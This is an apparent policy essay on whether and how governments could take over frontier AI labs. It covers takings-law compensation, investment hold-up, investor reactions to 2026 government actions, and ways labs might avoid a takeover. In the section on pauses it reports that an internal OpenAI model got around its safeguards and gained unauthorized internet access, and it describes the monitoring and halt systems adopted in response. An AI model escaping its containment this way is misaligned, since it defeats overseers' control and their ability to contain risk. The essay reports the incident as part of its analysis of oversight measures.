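The formula does little harm to owners when a company's debts clearly exceed what a buyer would pay for it. The plan also covers companies that are only "likely to fail", and these cases are more difficult because the shares may still have value and the owners could argue that the company would have recovered.

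For a solvent company, the formula would almost certainly be unconstitutional. In the 1880s Congress authorized the purchase of a lock and dam on the Monongahela River but barred the price from including the value of the owner's right to collect tolls. The Supreme Court ruled in 1893 that Congress may decide what to take but courts decide what compensation is just, and that the price had to include the value of that right. In *Kimball Laundry*, the court held that a government that takes over a business to keep running it must pay for any going-concern value it acquires. For a lab, that would include much of the value of its customers and organization, which the formula leaves out.

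New Consensus is right to worry about paying bubble prices. *Kimball Laundry* requires solid evidence of intangible value, and a court might reject a valuation based on one investor's purchase of a few shares. But a lab with billions in revenue and many competing buyers for its stock could probably meet that standard.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that Senator Sanders's one-time tax, payable in shares, is confiscation, because otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. The argument is strong, especially because Sanders wants control of the companies as well as money. But courts have very rarely treated a tax as a taking, so the outcome is less certain than the article suggests.

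### Foreign investors

Some foreign shareholders could also bring a claim before international arbitrators under an investment treaty. American treaties typically require payment of the market value immediately before an expropriation, excluding any change in value caused by early news of it. That would help an investor argue against the $200 billion price. But many investors are not covered by such a treaty. The United States has such an agreement with Singapore but not with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, although investors from both countries have put money into frontier labs. The treaties also usually allow governments to protect their essential security and impose general safety rules, so a claim over a release ban would be weak.

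### Consent in advance

A government could try to reduce the compensation it owes by making developers accept step-in as a condition of a license. Owners can sometimes sign away their right to compensation. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court found that one tenant had no claim when the government took its building, because its lease ended automatically if that happened. But that tenant had negotiated with a private landlord and could have rented elsewhere, whereas a developer can get its license only from the state.

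*Monsanto* is a closer comparison. The company had to give regulators its test data before it could sell a pesticide. The Supreme Court held that the company had no claim to compensation for data it submitted after the law made clear how the government might use and disclose them. It could have a claim for data it submitted earlier, while the law guaranteed confidentiality. By that reasoning, a developer that trained a model after a step-in law passed would have a weaker claim than one that had already spent billions of dollars on a model. The rulings on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also suggest that owners in a closely supervised industry can lose part of their claim even if they never signed an agreement.

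Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the state may not use a permit or benefit to pressure somebody into giving up a constitutional right. In cases about building permits, a demand for property must be closely connected to the harm the project might cause and roughly proportionate to it. Since 2024 this test has clearly applied to conditions set by a legislature as well as those an official imposes case by case. It is less clear how far the test applies to other kinds of license.

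In the raisin case, the government argued that the growers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins, but the court answered that selling ordinary produce is not a special government benefit. It distinguished *Monsanto* partly because raisins are a healthy snack rather than a dangerous pesticide. A model that can break into hospital networks is much more like the pesticide, though a developer could fairly argue that this comparison doesn't fit its ordinary chatbot, which is more like the raisins.

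A license condition that let the official hold the hacking model's weights until software firms had patched their products would probably be lawful, because it directly addresses the danger. Requiring the company to give up half of its shares before it could release any model would be much harder to defend. The government obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in a similar way, as a condition of approving a merger. Techdirt's *With Intel, Trump Continues His Race To Violate Every Clause* objects that there is something corrupt about making a company trade part of itself for a policy decision. U.S. Steel and its buyer accepted the bargain instead of challenging it in court.

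Requiring a developer to give up all compensation would also be risky. The official needs the weights to protect hospitals, but she can get them without making the owners bear the whole cost. Agreed payment terms are easier to justify. The license could set out how to calculate the rent, who bears operating losses and which date to use when valuing a permanent purchase, while preserving the right to appeal to a court.

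For models that already exist, the government could offer something in return for consent, such as public land. A developer that could have refused the offer and stayed in business would find it hard to claim later that the state forced it to agree.

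## Effects on investment

A right to take over an AI developer could reduce investment even if the state never used it. Suppose a lab spends $20 billion training a model that it expects to earn $26 billion after running costs. After the lab has spent the money, the state restricts who may buy the model, and expected earnings fall to $5 billion. The lab will still release the model, because $5 billion is better than nothing, but its investors will lose $15 billion. If they had foreseen the restriction, they would not have paid for the training.

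Economists call this problem hold-up. It can arise whenever one side must spend money it can't get back before the other side settles the terms. Much of the theory is about foreign companies in poor countries, but the model in Shotts (2015) also covers domestic firms. In it, a firm decides whether to build a factory, and the government then decides how to treat it. In the United States, full compensation would remove most of the problem, but courts rarely award any when the government only restricts sales.

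### Bargains that get worse with time

The economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that the first deal between a foreign company and a government favors the company, but power shifts to the government as the company's assets become hostages. For example, an oil company can refuse to drill, but it can't take a platform with it once the platform is built.

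Rich democracies also raise taxes on companies that have already invested. Britain raised its basic tax rate on North Sea oil from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall, 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*). The amount a company kept from each $100 of taxable profit fell from $55 to $25. Some companies protect themselves by investing in stages. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy program. It later resumed the project in six stages. One executive explained, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

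The bargain doesn't always shift towards the state. Thomas and Worrall cite research on the Mexican car industry, where local businesses came to depend on the foreign manufacturers and lobbied for them. Hospitals and banks that relied on a lab's models might also lobby for that lab.

Thomas and Worrall modelled when a government will keep a promise that no court can enforce. Suppose a company invests $10 billion a year, produces output worth $15 billion, and gives the government $2 billion of it. The government could seize the whole $15 billion, but the company would never invest again, and the government can't run the business itself. If the government values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, $2 billion a year forever is worth $20 billion to it, so it keeps its promise. If it values next year's dollar at only 50 cents, perhaps because an election is near, the same payments are worth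 $4 billion, so it seizes the output. The company would have to pay $7.5 billion a year to prevent that, and would lose money.

The agreement therefore lasts only while both sides expect to gain from continuing it. If everyone knew this year was the last, the government would seize the output, so nobody would invest. Even when an agreement is possible, investment starts lower than it would if the government could bind itself not to seize the business. The company does best by promising the government larger payments later. As those payments get closer, the government has more to lose by seizing the business, so the company can safely invest more. Investment may eventually reach the efficient level or stop short of it.

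A frontier lab is in some ways harder to hold up than an oil field. Its models become outdated within months, so a government that seized them would soon need new ones, which the lab's owners could refuse to fund. But this protection disappears if officials believe the next model is the last one they will need from the lab, for instance because it can do all later research itself. The government would then have no future investment to lose, as in the final year of Thomas and Worrall's economic model. The threat to stop investing also wouldn't deter an official who wants the lab to stop its work.

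### Putting a price on the risk

A simple formula gives the effect of a possible takeover on a company's value. Let V be what investors will pay for the company and r the yearly return they require. They expect a yearly profit of π. Each year there is also a chance λ that the state takes the company, in which case they lose V and receive compensation C. Their expected yearly return is π + λ(C − V), which has to equal rV. Rearranging gives

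V = (π + λC) / (r + λ)

Suppose yearly profit is 10 and investors require a 10% return. Without any risk of takeover, the company is worth 100.

| Yearly chance of takeover | Compensation | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 75 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 150 | 125 |

If the company would cost 80 to build, investors will build it when compensation for a takeover is 100 but not when it is 50. They are indifferent to a takeover at 100, because they get the full value of what they lose, and prefer one at 150.

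The formula assumes profit stays the same, but investors in AI labs are mostly paying for growth. If profit started at 10 and grew by 5% a year, the company would be worth 200 without the risk of takeover. A 10% yearly chance of takeover without compensation would reduce that to about 67, a loss of two-thirds instead of half, because more of the value comes from later years, when the owners may have already lost the company.

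A temporary step-in should cost investors less, because they get the company back. C is then the rent the state pays plus the value of the company on its return. The company's condition when it is returned matters much more to investors than the rent. If it comes back worth 80 and the state has paid 5 in rent, C is 85 and the company's value today is 92.5. If the researchers leave and it comes back worth 30, today's value falls to 67.5.

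The state may also be able to pay very little for control of a developer. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that it could seize only the controlling shares. At Anthropic, a trust would hold one special share that lets it appoint most of the directors, and a founders' company would hold another with 50.1% of the votes. Neither share carries a claim on profits, so Porcaro thinks the two might cost far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation at which Anthropic then hoped to go public.

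The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares, so their C would be whatever those shares were worth under state control, plus anything they won in court. They might lose little if the state ran the business much as before, but they could lose a great deal if it stopped selling the best model. Porcaro thinks their legal claim might be surprisingly weak, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors can already put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns. He admits that the approach is novel and that a court might be skeptical.

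### Taking only the successes

In the formula, a takeover is equally likely whether the company is doing well or badly, but a capability trigger applies only to labs that succeed in building powerful AI.

Suppose a new lab has a 10% chance of being worth 1,000 and will otherwise be worth 50. Its expected value is 100 + 45 = 145. If the state takes over every successful lab and pays 30% of its value, the owners of a successful lab receive 300 instead of 1,000, and the expected value falls to 75. If the state instead took over one lab in ten at random and paid 30%, the expected value would fall only to about 135. The state takes over the same number of labs on the same terms in both cases, but investors lose 48% of the expected value with the capability trigger and 7% with random selection.

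If the lab costs 100 to set up, investors would fund it at a value of 145 but not at 75. To raise the lab's value back to 100, the state would have to pay 550 for each success, or 55% of what the success is worth.

Paying the pre-test price works badly if investors expect the state to buy every successful lab that way, though it seems a fair compromise for a single purchase. If that price were 145, the lab would be worth only 59.5 before the test, because success would bring the owners 145 instead of 1,000. Investors would then pay no more than 59.5, which would lower the state's price again. The price would settle at 50, where success is worth no more to the owners than failure. A law could avoid this by requiring the state to pay a multiple of the pre-test price, but in this example the multiple would have to be 5.5 to restore the lab's pre-test value to 100.

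A narrower right discourages investment much less. If the official took only the hacking model, worth 200 of a successful lab's 1,000, and paid nothing for it, the expected value would be 125, so the lab would still be worth building.

Governments have timed takeovers in other industries to coincide with success. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), found that governments were more likely to nationalize oil companies when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak. But an oil company can be worth a lot at ordinary prices, whereas investors in a new AI lab may be relying almost entirely on the small chance of a very large success.

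### Estimates from other countries

Past expropriation gives a rough idea of λ. Thomas and Worrall report that governments in 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up at least 1,535 firms between 1960 and 1976. Those firms accounted for 4.4% of the book value of foreign-owned companies in those countries, or about a quarter of a percent a year. At that rate, the formula lowers a company's value only from 100 to about 97.5, even with no compensation. Another estimate is that governments took nearly 20% of foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba. That is a little over 1% a year, which gives a value of about 89.

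These averages conceal large differences between countries, and investors respond to them. Laura Alfaro, Sebnem Kalemli-Ozcan and Vadym Volosovych, in *Why Doesn't Capital Flow from Rich to Poor Countries?* (2008), compared countries' foreign investment per person from 1970 to 2000 with an index of institutional quality. They estimated that raising Peru's institutions to Australia's level would quadruple foreign investment in Peru. The index covers corruption, law and order and other factors besides expropriation risk, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of takeovers.

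In *Property Rights and Finance* (2002), Simon Johnson, John McMillan and Christopher Woodruff surveyed new manufacturers in Poland, Slovakia, Romania, Russia and Ukraine and compared how much of their profits the owners reinvested. Owners who felt least secure in their property reinvested roughly 40% less than those who felt most secure. The threats to their property included demands for bribes and protection money, which are very different from a published law with a right of appeal.

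Both studies suggest that the effect of insecure property can be large. Neither is enough to predict how American investors would react to a narrow power over AI models, because the countries and firms they compare differ in many other ways.

Stronger legal protection doesn't always reduce the risk of expropriation. *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation* uses data on seizures around the world from 1990 to 2014. In countries whose governments were seen as highly corrupt, stronger protection for foreign investors was associated with more expropriation, but not elsewhere. The paper suggests illicit deals as the explanation. For example, an owner and a corrupt official could share a generous guaranteed payment. An AI law that promised generous compensation would therefore need an independent valuer.

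### Anthropic's investors in 2026

Anthropic provides the best recent evidence, because the US government acted against it several times in the year it went public. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Around the end of May, the company nevertheless announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. In June, the Commerce Department's order took its two newest models offline.

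Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, asked whether Anthropic's valuation accounted for the risk that the government would switch off its main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected intervention. Linthicum also predicted a "chilling effect" on research, since OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model if an order like this could cost it billions of dollars.

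Investors were still willing to buy shares in Anthropic when it went public in November. The company sold them at $83 each, above the range it had proposed, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, up 17%, even though the main American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

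Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

The share sale is good evidence that a company can raise enormous sums soon after the state has shut down its best products. It doesn't show that state action had no effect on the price, since investors might have paid even more without it, and revenue growth could easily have hidden the difference. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) puts the May valuation at about 20.5 times yearly revenue. At that multiple, a company with $73 billion in revenue would be worth $1.5 trillion, so if revenue had risen above $73 billion, investors were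 paying less for each dollar of it than in May.

Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares in June, so there was no share price to track on the day of the order. Researchers could now measure the effect of a new order by comparing the change in Anthropic's share price with changes at other technology companies over the same few hours.

The Commerce Department's order lasted less than three weeks and left the company's managers and owners in place. jhallard expects a much stronger reaction to an actual seizure, because investors would see that the state could take any lab's secrets. jhallard predicts that the value of the whole industry would then fall, and that labs would struggle to raise the money to pay for computers they had already ordered. Nothing in 2026 has tested this prediction.

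Anthropic's contracts make the last step plausible. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports computing commitments of $750 billion, some with minimum payments that the company owes even if demand falls. Its customers, however, can cut their usage relatively quickly. According to the prospectus, failing to meet some obligations could put the company in default on others. Imperial Oil could wait between stages to see how the government behaved, but a lab with commitments like these has much less freedom to pause.

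### Clear rules and expected rescues

A published step-in right could make investors better off if it replaced something worse. Suppose they now fear a 5% yearly chance of an improvised takeover that would pay them only 20. Under the formula, the company is worth about 73. A law that doubled the chance to 10% but guaranteed compensation of 90 would raise that value to 95. But the law would have to limit the state's other powers, because investors would face both risks if officials could still use export controls in the old way whenever they liked. Investors would also have to believe that the government would pay the promised compensation.

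Investors in AI already face unclear rules. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the software security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg in June that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government judged Anthropic's models. Linthicum expected the two sides to make peace within days and then quarrel again six weeks later. A lab can't easily tell which research is likely to provoke an order, so it may cut back on harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. A precise threshold would let it continue harmless work with more confidence.

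State involvement can also encourage too much investment if people expect the state to rescue a failing lab. Suppose a lab wants to spend $100 billion on data centers, with $20 billion from its owners and $80 billion from lenders. There is an even chance that the data centers will be worth $160 billion or only $20 billion. Their average value is $90 billion, so the project should not go ahead. Lenders who bore the risk would demand $140 billion back if it succeeded, which would leave too little for the owners. But if the lenders expect the state to cover their losses, they will lend for a promise of $80 billion, ignoring interest. The owners then have an even chance of $80 billion or nothing, which averages $40 billion on an investment of $20 billion, and taxpayers lose $30 billion on average.

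In jhallard's story, the government guarantees a struggling lab's computing bills because the lab's failure would hurt the cloud companies that the rest of the stock market depends on. Such a guarantee creates moral hazard, and wiping out the shareholders would not remove it. The lab's lenders, landlords and cloud suppliers could still expect a rescue like the one for Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors, so they would have less reason to refuse credit to a reckless lab.

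A step-in law could accidentally create the same expectation. An official who takes over a lab has to keep paying its suppliers or they will stop serving it, and a supplier that knows this may sign a riskier contract. Congress could limit the effect by promising payment only for services provided during the step-in and leaving older debts and later minimum payments with the company.

### Investment that does harm

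A fall in investment isn't necessarily bad if the investment would have produced something dangerous. The lab in the earlier example costs 100 and has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000. If success would also give criminals a tool that did 600 of damage to hospitals and companies, the expected damage is 60. The cost and expected damage total 160, which is more than the lab's expected value of 145, so society is better off without it. Its owners would still build it, because they don't pay for the damage. A law that reduced the lab's expected value to 75 would stop them, because that is less than it costs to build.

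A step-in right is supposed to reduce the damage, which weakens this argument. If the official guarded the model so well that a success did only 100 of damage, the expected damage would be 10, and the lab would be worth building as long as her restrictions did not destroy most of its benefits. Low compensation would then prevent a useful project. The case for using low compensation to discourage dangerous models therefore weakens as the state gets better at controlling them.

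The chilling effect that worries Linthicum is therefore partly the purpose of a capability trigger. Anyone who expects the next hacking model to do more harm than good should be pleased if OpenAI hesitates to build it. But as Wysopal told Roytburg, companies use the same models to find flaws in their own software, so defenders would lose them too. A law that stopped American labs from building such models would help attackers if foreign labs built them anyway.

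Investors might also move their money instead of withdrawing it. Some would fund models that stay just below the threshold, which could help if it directed research towards safer products. Others would back labs abroad, where the American official could not step in. Linthicum expects some foreign customers to turn to suppliers in their own countries after orders like the one in June, though he thinks Europe has no real alternative yet. A trigger that sent the most dangerous research to a country with weaker controls would reduce American investment without making anyone safer.

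Congress could target the loss more precisely by paying owners the full value of a lab's ordinary products and much less for the extra value of a model above the threshold. Investors would still have good reason to fund a chatbot for banks, but less reason to fund a better hacking tool. These values would be hard to separate when one model does both jobs, and the valuer would have to estimate what the model would have earned without its dangerous abilities.

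## How companies could avoid or forestall a takeover

After the 2008 financial crisis, a council of American regulators gained the power to put large finance companies that were not banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision. In 2013 it chose GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric. GE Capital got rid of more than half its assets and relied less on short-term borrowing, and in 2016 the council released it. The insurer MetLife, which the council chose in 2014, sued instead. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2016, partly because the council had not considered what supervision would cost MetLife.

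Both companies escaped, but only GE Capital had to become less of a danger to the financial system to do it. A frontier developer that expected a step-in law could likewise make its systems safer, arrange its affairs so that the law did not apply, or make the consequences of stepping in so bad that officials held back. A trigger that never fires may have worked because developers made their systems safer, or failed because they moved the same danger somewhere the law doesn't reach.

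### Pauses and safety cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might be critically good at hacking. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

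OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research computers better and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff are expected to stop the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This large, continuing expense is evidence that the pause was more than public relations.

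About a month later, OpenAI had to stop again, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. An internal model had got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The August work had evidently left at least one gap in the safeguards. Disconnecting training runs from the internet was a cruder remedy but probably a better one, and an inspector could check it fairly easily.

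The pauses were also politically convenient. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) put the August slowdown and a threat of Senate action from Bernie Sanders in the same headline. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in mid-September Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan at about the time Altman was discussing a joint pause with rival labs. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing its training if it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

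None of this shows that the pauses were insincere. An official would need to know whether the changes were real, not why they were made. She would also need to know whether they would last, since OpenAI could reconnect its training runs to the internet next month without asking anyone.

Anthropic's delay was different because nothing had gone wrong. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had also held back some releases until its filters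 against misuse improved.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay achieved little. Its model of AI progress gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The forecasters expect that applying this wait throughout the coming acceleration would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

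But these figures measure time, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve security. If it made its weights much harder to steal, it reduced the risk, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date as they would have otherwise. The public can't yet tell whether it made them harder to steal. Outside evaluators, including METR, may be able to judge because Anthropic has given them roughly the access an employee has, but their findings will help only if they are free to publish them.

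In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers Anthropic's own measures as first steps towards a law, and wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training. That makes the delay hard to read as an attempt to keep the state out. Lifland supports that power, with misgivings, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public's interest. A power to block models is still much milder than a takeover, and a lab that already complies with it has a good argument that the state doesn't need to take it over.

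Congress could make that argument more reliable by turning voluntary pauses into enforceable promises. A developer would tell an agency what it had stopped, what had to change before it restarted, and who would check. As long as it kept the promise, the official could not step in unless the weights were in immediate danger. Developers might pause less often, since their lawyers would hesitate to let them announce a pause that a regulator could prolong. Congress could help by specifying in the law that a pause is not an admission of fault.

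OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach on September 28, during its second pause. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't reach the internet during training". The developer then sets out the evidence, perhaps a network diagram and the results of 500 attempted escapes, and explains why it is enough. A reviewer looks for a route to the internet that the developer missed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability can bring behavior that nobody predicted.

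A safety case lowers risk only if somebody can reject it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects that auditors chosen and paid by the labs would compete to cause them the least trouble. He also describes how xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing a minimal account of its safety practices. Anthropic's idea of letting the government assign evaluators would help here too. Qualified evaluators are scarce, however, so a developer with a safe model might have to wait for one. Lifland's group would rather limit the computing power that labs use for AI research, because it thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes over a safety case.

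### Staying outside the law

A developer can also leave its most dangerous model exactly as it is and avoid the trigger by changing something else.

| Response | A rule that would blunt it | What the rule costs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below a size limit | Let an agency add a smaller developer whose model passes the capability test | More small companies have to be tested |
| Splitting the company | Count affiliated companies together | A start-up may be covered because of who owns it |
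| Using a model without releasing it | Apply the law from the end of training | Inspectors have to work inside labs, and some research slows down |
| Moving abroad | Require a license to export model weights | Foreign offices and partners have to wait for permission |
| Rushing a release | Freeze the release after the first worrying result | Developers have a reason to test less |

American banks provide the best evidence on size limits. Suppose a bank with $9.9 billion in assets would face $20 million a year in extra costs once it passed $10 billion. If it earns 1% a year on its assets, growing by $1 billion would bring in only $10 million, so its profit would fall. It does better to stay below $10 billion until it can grow to about $12 billion at once, for instance by buying a competitor.

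Real banks behave much this way. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, stricter supervision began at $50 billion in assets. New York Community Bancorp had $48.9 billion at the end of 2016 and $49.1 billion at the end of 2017. Congress raised the threshold in May 2018, and by the end of that year the bank had $51.9 billion. In March 2023 it bought much of the failed Signature Bank and passed the $100 billion mark in a single quarter, growing from about $90 billion to about $124 billion.

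The economists Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao found that banks across the industry bunch just below the Dodd-Frank thresholds, and they used this bunching to estimate what the rules cost. Their estimate was substantial but well below what banks had reported. Lawmakers who rely on the AI industry's own figures could likewise overestimate the cost of a law. Employers also bunch below thresholds. France applies many labor rules from the 50th employee, and by one widely reported count in 2012 it had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50.

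The largest labs would not limit their sales to avoid an AI law that applies only above a certain size, because their revenue is many times the $500 million threshold in Lieu's bill. A newcomer with $490 million in sales would have more reason to stay under the threshold, and could remain exempt for another year by turning away new customers in December. A threshold based on training compute is easier to stay under, because a developer can recover some of the lost capability through later training.

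Companies can also change their legal form. In 2017 Zions, a Utah bank with about $66 billion in assets, announced that it would merge its parent company into the bank. The strictest rules applied to parent companies, so Zions would no longer be subject to them. Congress had anticipated such moves. Under a clause that bankers nicknamed "Hotel California", a large company that had taken bailout money could not escape supervision just by giving up its parent company's status. Zions had to ask the council of regulators to release it, and in 2018 the council agreed that it posed no significant threat. The clause seems to have worked well, since it made companies seek approval but still let one with a good case leave.

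California's AI law already adds affiliates' revenue to a developer's own. A lab with $800 million in revenue therefore can't avoid the $500 million threshold by putting its researchers in one company and its sales staff in another. But it could license its model to an independent seller and report only the fee, so a court might still have to decide whether the seller was really independent.

Keeping a model inside the company is a more serious way around the law, because a lab can profit from a model without selling it, for example by using it to write code or design the next model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but to internal ones only "in some cases". Internal use can be dangerous too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July, limited use by OpenAI staff exposed kinds of failure that pre-release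 tests had missed, and the company paused access.

Amodei would apply risk assessments from the start of training or internal use. He also proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. The rule would have to exempt safety research, which needs the newest models, so inspectors would have to judge which experiments were really about safety.

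A company could threaten to move abroad, but moving would be harder. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, and two days later he said it had no plans to leave. A frontier lab can't easily move its data centers, and Anthropic owes payments on computing contracts for years to come. A lab with a data center abroad could send its model weights there in an afternoon, however. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. Even under such a rule, a team of researchers could legally leave and train a new model in another country, though this would take longer than sending the weights.

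If a step-in law takes effect on January 1, a developer may release its model in December, before its safeguards are ready. If it publishes the weights, no later order can recall them. The law could cover models already on sale, but companies that had invested under the old rules would then have stronger claims for compensation. After the law takes effect, a developer could still rush out a release between a first warning and a final result, a period that lasted 25 days for Astra. Freezing releases during that period would prevent this, but it would also penalize the company that looked hardest for problems. Congress would have to combine the freeze with compulsory tests at fixed points in training, so that companies could not avoid it by testing less.

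### Making officials hesitate

The last group of responses gives the government more to lose by using the power, without changing the danger or the trigger. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* describes how OpenAI could benefit from a belief that the government would never let it collapse. The stock market now depends on enthusiasm for AI. OpenAI's deals with chip suppliers, data-center builders and foreign governments have given many powerful organizations an interest in its survival. AI is also becoming a utility and a strategic resource, and OpenAI has made itself almost synonymous with the industry.

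In Leicht's account, OpenAI gains more from that belief than it would from a bailout, because the belief reassures investors and makes politicians reluctant to withdraw their support. The belief helps most when nobody mentions it. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" in an interview, David Sacks ruled out a bailout on the White House's behalf and Altman disowned the idea.

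Leicht doubts that the government would rescue a failing AI company. The US government saved the carmakers because they employed many voters in swing states, and it saved Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed the company. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, and if it failed, other companies could use its chips and data centers. Voters dislike AI, so a bailout could also hurt the politicians who approved it.

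Being indispensable protects a lab much less reliably from a takeover than from a collapse. Officials will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals need, but the same need gives them a reason to keep it running under someone else's control. A lab is therefore safest when the state can shut it down but has no legal power to run it. Lieu's bill would create roughly this arrangement.

Continuity plans would weaken this defense if the law made hospitals, power companies and government agencies pay for a fallback model from a rival developer. Doing this early would help, because an agency that has spent ten years building software around one lab's model will tell the official that it can't switch, which may be true.

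Popularity can also protect a company. In March 2024 TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would force its Chinese owner to sell the app. The calls overwhelmed some offices, but the committee still approved the bill 50 to 0. After the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, however, President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it until a deal closed a year later. An official who is free to wait might similarly delay acting against the developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Requiring officials to either act or publish their reasons for not acting would make delay harder, but it would also push cautious officials towards unnecessary action.

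### Shares, definitions and lawsuits

Altman had been pitching a government stake to administration officials well before Sanders announced his bill, according to Lichtenberg. By July OpenAI was offering 5% of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes such deals as President Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Whoever had the idea first, the owners would keep much more of the company by giving up 5% if that prevents Sanders's bill, which would take half.

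The stake would also expose the Treasury to losses. If a sales restriction cut OpenAI's value by 20%, the government's shares would lose about $8.5 billion in value. That is a small sum for the United States, but news coverage of the loss would embarrass the official who issued the order. Congress could forbid the government to accept shares from any company covered by a step-in law. The public would then give up a possible share of the profits, unless Congress raised the money through an ordinary tax.

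Companies could lobby over legal definitions, which is cheaper than giving away shares. In 2022 OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Earlier drafts of the AI Act had suggested treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, but the version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 did not. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied, so the change can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. The industry has since spent far more on politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with over $100 million in commitments from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

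A law's effect can depend on a few words. Bullock examines a draft of the Great American AI Act, a compromise between Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thinks courts would probably read this phrase to cover more than the three existing state laws on catastrophic risk. The draft would also let an agency penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's findings. A lobbyist could try to weaken a step-in law through a similar gap while leaving its capability threshold in place, so that the law still looked strict.

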